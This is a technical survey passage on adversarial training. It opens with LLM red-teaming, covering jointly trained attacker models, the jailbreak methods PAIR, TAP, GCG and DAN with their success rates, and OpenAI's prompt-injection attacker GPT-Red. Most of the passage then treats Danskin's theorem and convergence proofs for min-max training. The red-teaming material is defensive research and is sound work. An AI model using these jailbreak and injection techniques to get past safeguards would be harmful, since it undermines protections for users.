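If joint training cycles, a late attacker may do poorly against an early defender because it has forgotten attacks that used to work. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested this in *GPT-Red* by pairing attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender. The attacker's success against its current opponent dipped repeatedly, as the defender learned to resist one strategy and the attacker moved on to another, but the attackers did not forget how to beat earlier defenders. The experiment used one family of tasks and a relatively small defender, so it does not rule out cycles in other settings.

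Loss of diversity is better documented. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. With joint training, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. However, a safer defender may not require diverse attacks. Joint training without hidden reasoning produced the least diverse attacks, but at 14 billion parameters, its defender was about as safe as the one trained with hidden reasoning.

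In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, attackers trained jointly with a single defender often settled on a small class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses encouraged the attacker to adapt to each one. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that succeeded against one did not always work on the others.

### Attackers from outside training

Training the attacker to jailbreak accounts for only a small part of AdvGame's improvement on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests. Attacks on the original Qwen2.5-7B model succeeded 69.6% of the time, and AdvGame reduced this to 8.5%. A version whose attacker learned only the output format reduced it to 16.6%, achieving about 87% of the improvement. Using moving averages of the models to generate the training data mattered more than training the attacker. When the current models generated the data instead,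 the success rate was 49.5%.

Paulus and colleagues also tested their defender against attackers not used in training. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, for Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR and TAP refine readable prompts, while GCG uses the defender's gradients to search for text that need not be readable.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
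| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker, ten attempts | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam disappears against GCG. The penalty for diverging from the starting model keeps AdvGame's attacker close to ordinary language, so its defender trains little on unreadable prompts like GCG's. On Llama3.1-8B, well-known jailbreak prompts from the DAN collection succeeded 42.0% of the time against AdvGame, compared with 49.3% against the original model. AdvGame also cut that model's compliance from 98.8% to 69.9% on harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble harmful ones.

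Liu and colleagues report a larger benefit for Self-RedTeam. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the success of PAIR by 39%, compared with 17% in the table. The success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that spans several turns of conversation, fell only from 88% to 80%.

OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much computation as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection, which places malicious instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. GPT-5.6 then trained on attacks that GPT-Red had generated. In tests on attacks and tasks withheld from this training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public red-teaming challenge. The scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but it had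 already trained on attacks from GPT-Red. A separate test used attacks that people had written for earlier models and had not adapted to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after a human check corrected one grading error.

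## When the adversarial gradient is a descent direction

After PGD finds a perturbation, the defender takes a gradient step that lowers the loss at that perturbation. The step ignores the rest of the threat set, so it could raise the loss at another perturbation. Researchers usually justify the step with Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, but the theorem implies less than Mądry and colleagues inferred from it.

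### Danskin's theorem

For one training example, write $g(\theta,\delta)=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ for the loss at a perturbation $\delta$ and $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta)$ for the worst-case loss over the threat set $S$. The theorem requires $S$ to be compact, so that some perturbation attains the maximum, and requires $g$ and $\nabla_\theta g$ to be continuous in both $\theta$ and $\delta$. The usual threat sets are compact, but *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) notes that compactness may not hold if the attacker chooses among probability distributions over perturbations.

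Under these conditions, the worst-case loss has a rate of change in every direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\lim_{t\to0^+}\frac{\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)}{t}=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta).$$

Here $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. They all have the same loss at $\theta$, so after a small step the worst of them is the one whose loss has risen most or fallen least.

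A descent direction is one in which every sufficiently small step lowers the loss. If only one perturbation $\delta^*$ is worst, then $\phi$ is differentiable at $\theta$ with gradient $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$, and a sufficiently small step against a nonzero gradient lowers the worst-case loss. If several perturbations tie, $\phi$ may have no gradient. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) points out that the theorem then provides only directional derivatives.

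### The faulty corollary

Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary without the uniqueness condition. It claims that the gradient at any one worst perturbation $\bar\delta$, if nonzero, gives a descent direction for $\phi$. Their proof sets $h=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\bar\delta)$ and applies the theorem:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)\;\ge\;h^\top h\;>\;0.$$

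This correctly shows that the worst-case loss rises along $h$. But training moves along $-h$, and a function that rises in one direction need not fall in the opposite one. For $-h$, the theorem gives only

$$\phi'(\theta;-h)\ge-\|h\|^2,$$

which does not rule out a positive rate.

The corollary would be correct if the inner problem were a minimization. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) proves this for an attacker who changes both the input and the model to lower the same loss. The maximum in the theorem becomes a minimum, so the rate of change along $-h$ is at most $-\|h\|^2$. Intuitively, lowering the loss at one minimizer lowers the minimum, whereas lowering a maximum requires lowering the loss at every maximizer.

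Latorre, Krawczuk, Dadi and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to the corollary, showing that a step against the gradient at an optimal perturbation can increase the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, illustrates the error with the game $xy$ from the section on cycling, whose worst-case loss is $|x|$. At $x=0$ every $y$ gives the same loss. Choosing $y=1$ gives a gradient of 1, but stepping left, against that gradient, raises $|x|$. However, $x=0$ is already the minimum, so no step could lower the worst-case loss.

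A two-parameter example shows that the step can fail even when a better one exists. Suppose the attacker has four perturbations, with losses $\theta_1+2\theta_2$, $\theta_1-2\theta_2$, $-\theta_1+2\theta_2$ and $-\theta_1-2\theta_2$. The worst-case loss is $|\theta_1|+2|\theta_2|$. At $\theta=(1,0)$, the first two perturbations, A and B, tie for the highest loss. Their parameter gradients are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$.

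A step against A's gradient lowers the loss at A at a rate of 5 per unit of learning rate. The same step raises the loss at B at a rate of $-(1,2)\cdot(1,-2)=3$, so the worst-case loss rises at rate 3. A step along $(-1,0)$ would instead lower the loss at both perturbations at rate 1.

### A subgradient can be useful without giving descent

The loss in this example is convex in the parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper, uses a version of Danskin's theorem for this case, in which the gradient at any one worst perturbation is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. A subgradient $v$ at $\theta$ is a vector that satisfies

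$$\phi(\theta')\ge\phi(\theta)+v^\top(\theta'-\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta'.$$

The inequality bounds the loss from below, so it cannot guarantee that a step against $v$ lowers the loss. But it does guarantee that a short enough step brings the parameters closer to any minimizer $\theta^*$:

$$\|\theta-\eta v-\theta^*\|^2\le\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2-2\eta\big(\phi(\theta)-\phi(\theta^*)\big)+\eta^2\|v\|^2.$$

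The table shows both kinds of step in the example with $\eta=0.1$. The single-perturbation method uses A when A and B tie.

| Step | $\theta$, one perturbation | Loss | $\theta$, along $(-1,0)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 |
| 1 | (0.9, −0.2) | 1.3 | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0.7, −0.2) | 1.1 | (0.7, 0) | 0.7 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |

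The step against A raises the loss from 1.0 to 1.3 and makes B the only worst perturbation. The next step, against B, corrects for this, and after every second step the two methods have the same loss. Every step moves closer to the minimum at $(0,0)$, so a step that raises the loss need not slow training.

A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the subgradient inequality can fail. If the loss is smooth, the gradient at one worst perturbation is still a generalized subgradient, but a step in the opposite direction may not bring the parameters closer to a minimum.

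### Danskin's Descent Direction

The algorithm of Latorre and colleagues, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), looks for a step that lowers the loss at several perturbations at once. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, set out the procedure for a minibatch:

1. Run PGD $M$ times from different starting points, which gives $M$ perturbed copies of the batch.
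2. For each copy, compute the parameter gradient of the average loss.
3. Find the shortest vector in the convex hull of the $M$ gradients, that is, the shortest weighted average with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.
4. Rescale this vector to length 1 and step against it.

In the example, a weight of $a$ on A gives the average $(1,\,4a-2)$. This average is shortest at $a=1/2$, where it equals $(1,0)$. In general, the shortest vector $v$ in the hull satisfies $v^\top u\ge\|v\|^2$ for every $u$ in the hull, because otherwise moving from $v$ toward $u$ would give a shorter vector. A step along $-v$ therefore lowers the loss on every copy at a rate of at least $\|v\|^2$. If $v=0$, no direction lowers the loss on every copy. This happens in Cevher's example, where the gradients range from $-1$ to $1$.

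The guarantee covers only the perturbations that PGD has found. If each run in the example is equally likely to find A or B, two runs find the same one half the time, and DDi then takes the same bad direction as ordinary training. With ten runs, this happens about 0.2% of the time. In a real batch, the tied perturbations of different examples can combine in many more ways than $M$ copies can represent.

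DDi needs $M$ attacks and $M$ parameter gradients for each update. Ordinary training with 7-step PGD computes eight gradients per update, seven for the attack and one for the parameters. With $M=10$, DDi computes 80. It must also store the ten parameter gradients, each as large as the network, and solve a small quadratic problem for the ten weights.

### What the experiments found

On CIFAR-10, DDi increased robustness faster than PGD training early on, and Latorre and colleagues describe it as more stable. The networks in this comparison had smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the current batch. With ReLU units and batch normalization, PGD training still performed better, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher, a coauthor, remarks that the lack of descent does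 not seem to matter in practice.

Raina and colleagues, again including Cevher, then tried DDi on text classifiers. The table gives results for one model on movie reviews. TextFooler is an attack that replaces words, and confidence is the average probability the model assigns to its predicted class on clean text.

| Training | Gradients rescaled to length 1 | Confidence | Accuracy under TextFooler |
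|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 97.1% | 17.8% |
| PGD | No | 97.6% | 19.9% |
| Standard | Yes | 99.96% | 47.2% |
| PGD | Yes | 99.96% | 58.0% |
| DDi | Yes | 99.97% | 56.5% |
| Standard, with confidence raised afterwards | No | 99.98% | 54.4% |

DDi appears to triple the accuracy under attack, but PGD training with rescaled gradients does slightly better, so combining several gradients cannot explain the gain. Raina and colleagues traced the model's overconfidence to the rescaling. The attack searches for words that change the model's confidence, and these are hard to find if the confidence stays near 100%.

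The last row shows that such a gain does not always mean the model is more robust. Raina and colleagues multiplied the standard model's output scores by a constant, which leaves every predicted label unchanged. Any word substitution that fooled the original model therefore still works, yet measured accuracy under attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. When they corrected the confidence of the overconfident models before attacking, most of the apparent robustness disappeared. They did not test image classifiers, so this does not refute the CIFAR-10 results. However, a fair comparison with PGD would rescale the gradients in both methods or in neither.

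### Are exact ties too rare to matter?

The corollary is correct for almost all parameters. By Danskin's theorem, the worst-case loss is locally Lipschitz, so it is differentiable except on a set of zero volume. Wherever it is differentiable, all the worst perturbations have the same parameter gradient, so any one of them gives the right direction. In the example, A and B tie only on the line $\theta_2=0$, and random starting weights would almost never lie on it.

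Training can still head toward ties, because lowering the worst loss eventually brings it level with the next worst. In the example, the minimum is a tie. With a finite step, a near-tie can also cause the worst-case loss to rise. At $\theta=(1,\,0.05)$, A is the only worst perturbation, with a loss of 1.1 compared with 0.9 at B. A step against A's gradient raises the loss at B by $3\eta$, so the worst-case loss rises if $\eta$ exceeds about 0.067. At $\theta=(1,\,0.005)$ the limit is a tenth of that, and it keeps shrinking as the two losses get closer, so no fixed learning rate is small enough for every near-tie.

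Near-ties in loss seem common. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly concentrated, although the perturbations lay about as far apart as random points in the threat set. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows the same pattern and concludes that optimized perturbations are typically not unique. But these measurements cover the perturbations and their losses, not their parameter gradients. Two very different perturbations can have nearly the same parameter gradient, in which case a step against either gradient lowers the loss at both.

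Averaging over a minibatch can reduce the problem. Suppose all 128 examples in a batch have the same tie between A and B, and PGD picks one at random for each example. The average gradient is $(1,s)$, where $|s|$ is typically about 0.18, and the worst-case loss changes at rate $-1+2|s|\approx-0.65$. This is roughly the effect of DDi, with one attack per example. Averaging helps only if the choices are reasonably independent. If PGD picked A every time, the loss would rise at rate 3 as before.

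The evidence on real minibatches is indirect. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* finds that parameter gradients are larger and more variable in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The finding does not show how much of the variation comes from ties, and noisy gradients can make individual steps raise the loss even without ties. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD examples decrease steadily over training. That is good evidence of progress against PGD, but a zigzag like the one in the table would also look like a steady decrease over thousands of steps.

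### ReLU networks

A ReLU unit has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so a ReLU network violates the theorem's smoothness condition. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will never encounter the kinks because they have measure zero. Their argument is reasonable for randomly chosen inputs, but the attacker does not choose inputs at random.

Suppose the loss is

$$g(\theta,\delta)=\tfrac{\theta}{2}-|\delta-\theta|,\qquad \delta\in[-1,1],$$

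which a network can compute with two ReLU units, since $|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. For every $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, the only worst perturbation is $\delta=\theta$, exactly on the kink. The worst-case loss is $\theta/2$, with slope $1/2$. If PGD stops just below the kink, however, the parameter gradient there is $-1/2$, so a small gradient step increases $\theta$ and raises the worst-case loss. No perturbations tie in this example, and the problem affects a whole interval of parameters instead of isolated points.

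In larger networks too, the worst perturbation can lie on a kink. Within any region of inputs where the same ReLU units are active, the network's scores are linear in the input, so the cross-entropy loss is convex. A convex function on a box cut by flat boundaries reaches its maximum at a corner. With an $\ell_\infty$ threat set, some worst perturbation therefore lies either at a corner of the threat set, where every pixel has changed by the full $\varepsilon$, or on at least one kink. This argument does not show how often kinks matter in trained networks. The better results for PGD training with ReLU units suggest that kinks do not prevent training from working, although batch normalization also differed in that comparison.

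### When PGD misses the maximum

PGD may stop at a local maximum or before reaching any maximum. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran an automatically tuned version of PGD for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images. They found that AutoAttack's default iteration limit often stopped the attack too early, and that even 500 iterations could be too few. Attacks used in training usually run for far fewer iterations. Liang and colleagues warn that parameter gradients can be misleading if the attack falls well short of the maximum.

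Mądry and colleagues respond that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller threat set $S'$, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to $S'$. If the loss is smooth and $S'$ contains no other equally bad perturbation, the gradient gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss over $S'$. But the worst perturbation in the full threat set may lie outside $S'$, and a step in this direction can raise the loss there. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to inexact attacks, and relies on the good empirical robustness of trained models, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

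A nearly optimal attack can still give the wrong direction. At $\theta=(1,\,0.001)$ in the earlier example, the loss is 1.002 at A and 0.998 at B. An attack that returns B misses the maximum by 0.4%, but stepping against B's gradient increases A's loss at a rate of 3.

The error is less serious if the gradient only has to serve as an approximate subgradient. If the loss is convex in the parameters and the attack misses the maximum by $\Delta$, the gradient $v$ at the perturbation it returns satisfies

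$$\phi(\theta')\ge\phi(\theta)-\Delta+v^\top(\theta'-\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta'.$$

This is the subgradient inequality with an error of $\Delta$, so a small error only slightly weakens the guarantee of moving closer to a minimizer. Convergence proofs for inexact attacks can use such bounds without requiring every step to lower the worst-case loss.

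## Convergence when the inner attack is only approximate

An attack that stops short of the worst perturbation gives the defender a slightly wrong parameter gradient. If the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, a small error in the attack causes only a small error in the gradient, and stochastic gradient descent still approaches a stationary point. Most convergence proofs for adversarial training assume this strong concavity, but it fails even for a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss.

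### From attack error to gradient error

As in the previous section, $g(\theta,\delta)$ is the loss at perturbation $\delta$ and $\phi(\theta)$ is its maximum over the threat set $S$. Suppose $g$ is $\mu$-strongly concave in $\delta$, meaning that it curves downward at least as sharply as $-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2$ in every direction. Suppose also that $g$ is smooth, meaning that moving $\theta$ or $\delta$ by a distance $r$ changes the parameter gradient by at most $Lr$, and moving $\theta$ by $r$ changes the input gradient by at most $Lr$.

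Under strong concavity, the worst perturbation $\delta^*$ is unique, so by Danskin's theorem the worst-case loss $\phi$ is differentiable. When $\theta$ changes, $\delta^*$ moves at most $L/\mu$ times as far. Therefore $\phi$ is smooth too, and its gradient changes by at most $\beta=L+L^2/\mu$ times the change in $\theta$.

Let $\hat\delta$ be the perturbation that the attack returns. Its first-order gap is

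$$c=\max_{\delta\in S}\;\nabla_\delta g(\theta,\hat\delta)^\top(\delta-\hat\delta),$$

the largest gain that a linear approximation of the loss at $\hat\delta$ predicts for any allowed move. Strong concavity gives two inequalities:

$$g(\theta,\delta^*)\le g(\theta,\hat\delta)+c-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\delta^*-\hat\delta\|^2,\qquad g(\theta,\hat\delta)\le g(\theta,\delta^*)-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\delta^*-\hat\delta\|^2.$$

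Adding them gives $\mu\|\delta^*-\hat\delta\|^2\le c$. The attack is thus within $\sqrt{c/\mu}$ of the worst perturbation, and the error in the parameter gradient is at most

$$L\sqrt{c/\mu}.$$

With $L=10$, $\mu=1$ and $c=0.01$, the gradient error can be as large as 1. Halving it requires a gap four times smaller.

While the true gradient is longer than this error, a small enough step against the computed gradient still lowers the worst-case loss. Once the true gradient is shorter than the error, the computed gradient may point the wrong way. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, turned this argument into a theorem. If every attack has a gap of at most $c$, then with a suitable learning rate, $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent satisfy

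$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\phi(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\beta B}{T}}+\frac{2L^2c}{\mu}.$$

Here $\phi$ is averaged over the training examples, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the minibatch gradient, and $B$ is the difference between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the first term, but more training cannot lower the second. In the numerical example the second term is 2, which corresponds to a gradient of length 1.4. Reducing that length to 0.1 would require a gap of 0.00005.

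### Training with a target gap

For an $\ell_\infty$ threat set, the gap has a simple formula:

$$c=\varepsilon\|\nabla_\delta g\|_1-\hat\delta^\top\nabla_\delta g.$$

Wang and colleagues' first-order stationary condition is zero when every pixel has moved the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose two pixels have gradients 3 and $-1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the perturbation is $(0.1,\,0.05)$. The first pixel has moved as far as it can and adds nothing. The second should be at $-0.1$, which is 0.15 away, and its gradient has size 1, so the measure equals $1 \times 0.15 = 0.15$. On CIFAR-10, PGD attacks with smaller values had a higher loss and fooled the network more often.

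Wang and colleagues then found that PGD produced attacks with small gaps more easily at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They suspected that training used strong attacks too early, so they replaced PGD with one-step FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. Pan's FGSM runs, described earlier, collapsed at around epoch 20, so the timing of the switch to PGD may matter.

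Their training schedule, called Dynamic, sets a target gap for each epoch. On CIFAR-10 the target starts at 0.5, falls linearly to zero by epoch 100, and stays there. PGD stops on each example as soon as its gap reaches the target, or after 10 steps. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies with $\varepsilon=8/255$. Curriculum is an earlier method that gradually increases the number of PGD steps, and C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a different loss function.

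| Network | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer network | Standard PGD | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| 8-layer network | Curriculum | 72.4% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| 8-layer network | Dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| WideResNet | Standard PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet | Curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

Dynamic improves by 2 to 3 points under PGD but by at most 1 point under C&W, so part of the improvement may be specific to PGD.

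The convergence theorem doesn't explain the gain. The same proof works if the gap varies from step to step, with the average gap in place of $c$. The schedule's targets average about 0.21, whereas standard training aims for zero throughout, so the theorem gives the schedule a worse guarantee. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples interfere with feature learning early in training, an effect the theorem doesn't model.

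Weak early attacks also save time. *Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) starts training with a few large PGD steps per attack and moves to many small ones. It reports similar or better robustness in a third to a half of the usual training time. Its convergence theorem also has an error floor, but as printed, the floor depends on how far the attack moves the image from the original, not on how close the attack comes to the worst perturbation. A good attack and a bad one of the same size therefore give the same floor.

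### Cheaper attacks and larger batches

Most of the cost of PGD comes from propagating gradients back through the whole network at every step. A method called YOPO ("you only propagate once") reduces this cost by making $m$ full passes and taking $n$ attack steps after each. During those $n$ steps it recomputes only the first layer's part of the gradient and keeps the rest frozen. Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, proved a convergence bound with an error floor proportional to

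$$A\,q^{\,mn+1}+C\,(n-1)^2,\qquad 0<q<1,$$

where $A$, $C$ and $q$ depend on the network and the loss. The first term shrinks as the attack takes more steps, and the second grows as the frozen gradients become outdated. With $A=1$, $q=0.9$, $C=0.001$ and $m=5$, the sum is 0.53 at $n=1$, about 0.06 at $n=7$, and 0.36 at $n=20$. In MNIST experiments with $m=5$ and $m=10$, accuracy under attack likewise fell quickly once $n$ was too large.

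*Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes training spread over several machines. Its bound on the average squared gradient also falls like $1/\sqrt T$, with separate error terms for the attack, minibatch noise and the compression of gradients sent between machines. On ImageNet, using 36 GPUs instead of 6 cut the time per epoch from 6,022 to 1,960 seconds, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.5% to 36.0%. Without a separate learning rate for each layer, it fell to 31.0%. Training with one-step attacks on 6 GPUs gave 37.2%, almost the same as with PGD. In these runs, which used a small $\varepsilon$ of $2/255$, per-layer learning rates therefore affected accuracy much more than the choice of attack did.

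Both analyses assume strong concavity and measure the attack's error by the norm of the input gradient. But this gradient can be nonzero even at the worst perturbation, if that perturbation is on the edge of the threat set. For example, if the loss is $-\tfrac12(\delta-2)^2$ and $\delta$ must lie between $-1$ and 1, the worst perturbation is $\delta=1$, where the gradient is 1. The first-order gap is zero there, as it should be, so it is the better measure for attacks that use their full budget.

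### Testing the concavity premise

For a linear classifier, the cross-entropy loss at a perturbed input is

$$g(w,\delta)=\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top(x+\delta)}\big).$$

This function is convex in $\delta$, but the theorems need it to curve downward. The premise also fails for every ReLU network, because the cross-entropy loss is convex between kinks (see the previous section).

$\phi$ is not smooth either. With an $\ell_\infty$ threat set, the linear classifier's worst-case loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1})$, which has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero. Training still works because PGD easily finds the worst corner of the threat set and the remaining problem is convex in $w$. Strong concavity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

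Without concavity, the gap can be small even when a much stronger attack exists. Suppose an example's score is $s(1+\delta)$, a positive score is correct, and $\varepsilon=2$. With $s=1$, the gap at the unperturbed input is 0.54, correctly indicating that a better attack exists. Raising $s$ to 20 leaves the predictions unchanged, but the loss becomes so flat at $\delta=0$ that the gap falls below one ten-millionth. Moving to $\delta=-2$ still makes the prediction wrong and raises the loss from nearly zero to 20. The extreme confidence that Raina and colleagues found in text classifiers would make the gap misleadingly small in the same way.

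Wang and colleagues defend the premise by citing Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), who replace the hard limit $\varepsilon$ with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. A large enough penalty makes the attacker's objective strongly concave for any smooth loss, but it can also change which perturbation the attacker chooses. Suppose a classifier has a single weight of 2, the input is 0.5 with label $+1$, and $\varepsilon=1$. Subtracting $\delta^2$ from the loss makes the attacker's problem strongly concave with $\mu=1$. The attacker then stops at $\delta=-0.5$, on the decision boundary, where the loss is 0.69. Without the penalty, the attacker would choose $\delta=-1$, where the loss is 1.31. The theorem applies to the penalized game, in which this input never crosses the boundary.

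### Weaker conditions and their rates

If the loss is concave but not strongly concave, the worst perturbation can jump when the parameters change slightly. In the game $xy$ from earlier, the worst-case loss $|x|$ has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at its minimum. The slope is therefore useless for measuring how close $x$ is to zero. Convergence proofs instead use a smoothed version called the Moreau envelope:

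$$\tilde\phi(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\big[\phi(\theta')+L\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\big].$$

A small gradient of $\tilde\phi$ means that $\theta$ is close to a point where $\phi$ is nearly stationary. For example, if $\phi(x)=|x|$ and $L=1$, the gradient of $\tilde\phi$ at $x=0.001$ is only 0.002.

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020) proved rates for gradient descent-ascent in which the attacker has a larger learning rate than the defender. Nouiehed and others (2019) studied attackers whose loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

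$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_\delta g\|^2\ge\mu\Big(\max_{\delta'}g(\theta,\delta')-g(\theta,\delta)\Big).$$

Under this condition, any point where the gradient vanishes is a global maximum. A loss can satisfy the condition without being concave, as $-\delta^2-3\sin^2\delta$ does. The table shows how the number of gradient steps grows as the required gradient length $\nu$ shrinks.

| Attacker's problem | Exact gradients | Minibatch gradients |
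|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave (Lin and others) | $\nu^{-2}$ | $\nu^{-4}$ |
| Concave (Lin and others) | $\nu^{-6}$ | $\nu^{-8}$ |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz (Nouiehed and others) | $\nu^{-2}$, up to logarithms | not covered |

With exact gradients, halving $\nu$ takes 4 times as many steps in the strongly concave case and 64 times as many in the concave case. Nouiehed and others also have a method for concave problems that needs about $\nu^{-3.5}$ steps, but it is designed to find a point where both players' gradients are small, so its step count is not directly comparable with the others. The minibatch rate in the strongly concave case matches the first term in Wang and colleagues' theorem.

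Neither weaker condition covers the linear classifier. Its loss is not concave in $\delta$, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz result assumes that the attacker has no limit $\varepsilon$, but without that limit the loss has no maximum. Qiu, Jiang and Chen (2023) add that such conditions are hard to check in practice (*A Quasi-Newton Subspace Trust Region Algorithm for Nonmonotone Variational Inequalities*).

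Another approach puts the condition on the attack instead of the loss. Suppose the attack always comes within $\Delta$ of the highest loss in the threat set. If the loss is smooth in the parameters, the gradient $v$ at the attack satisfies

$$\phi(\theta')\ge\phi(\theta)-\Delta+v^\top(\theta'-\theta)-\tfrac L2\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\quad\text{for every }\theta'.$$

This is the approximate subgradient inequality from the previous section, with an extra term for nonconvexity. Jin and colleagues used it to show that descent converges until the squared gradient norm of the Moreau envelope reaches a floor of $4L\Delta$. With $L=10$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the floor is 0.4. The proof does not require concavity, and it covers the linear classifier when PGD finds the worst corner. For a neural network, however, the defender usually cannot tell whether an attack is within $\Delta$ of the maximum.

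### Where training can end without such structure

If the attacker improves its perturbation only locally, the players may not settle anywhere useful. Suppose both choose numbers between $-2$ and 2, with $x$ minimizing and $y$ maximizing

$$xy+0.05y^2-0.025y^4.$$

The defender's best choice is $x=0$, which limits the payoff to 0.025. The attacker's best responses are then $y=1$ and $y=-1$, but neither forms a stationary pair with $x=0$. At $y=1$, for example, the defender could lower the payoff by decreasing $x$ with $y$ held fixed. The only stationary pair is $(0,0)$, where $y$ is a local minimum of the payoff that the attacker is trying to maximize.

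Gradient descent-ascent doesn't reach that pair either. With very small steps, the players settle on a loop around $(0,0)$ at a distance of about 1.15. The extragradient method's damping shrinks with the step size, so it can't stop the loop when the steps are small. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2021) prove that a wide class of min-max algorithms can converge to spurious sets like this one, which may contain no stationary points. If the attacker solves the inner problem completely at every step, the loop doesn't occur, because descent on the worst-case loss takes $x$ to 0.

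Jin and colleagues proposed the local minimax point as a more suitable target for sequential games. At such a point, no nearby perturbation has a higher loss. If the defender then moves slightly, the attacker can restore at least the original loss with a small adjustment, whose permitted size shrinks to zero as the defender's move does. Qiu and colleagues state a necessary condition, that the point must be stationary for both players. The converse is false. In the example, $(0,0)$ is stationary for both players, but there is no local minimax point, even though $x=0$ is the best choice globally. Almost no algorithm is guaranteed to converge to a local or global minimax point when the loss is neither convex for the defender nor concave for the attacker.

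### Hardness with separate constraints

Finding a stationary point is easy when there is only one player. With a step size of $1/L$, each gradient step lowers an $L$-smooth loss by at least $\nu^2/(2L)$ as long as the gradient norm exceeds $\nu$, so the norm falls to $\nu$ or below within $2LB/\nu^2$ steps. In a min-max problem, the attacker's steps can undo the defender's progress, and in general no single quantity falls at every step.

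Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021) proved that finding an approximate stationary pair is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems, including computing a Nash equilibrium, that always have a solution but have no known efficient algorithm. However, their proof needed coupled constraints, in which one player's options depend on the other's choice. In adversarial training, the threat set does not depend on the parameters, so the result does not apply.

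Coupled constraints can themselves make a min-max problem hard. According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), such problems remain PPAD-hard even if the payoff is concave for the maximizing player. With separate constraints, algorithms solve the concave case in time polynomial in $1/\nu$ and the number of variables.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, settled the uncoupled case by proving that finding approximate stationary pairs is PPAD-hard when every variable ranges from 0 to 1 independently of the others. Unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient algorithm, no algorithm can find such pairs in time polynomial in $1/\nu$ and the number of variables.

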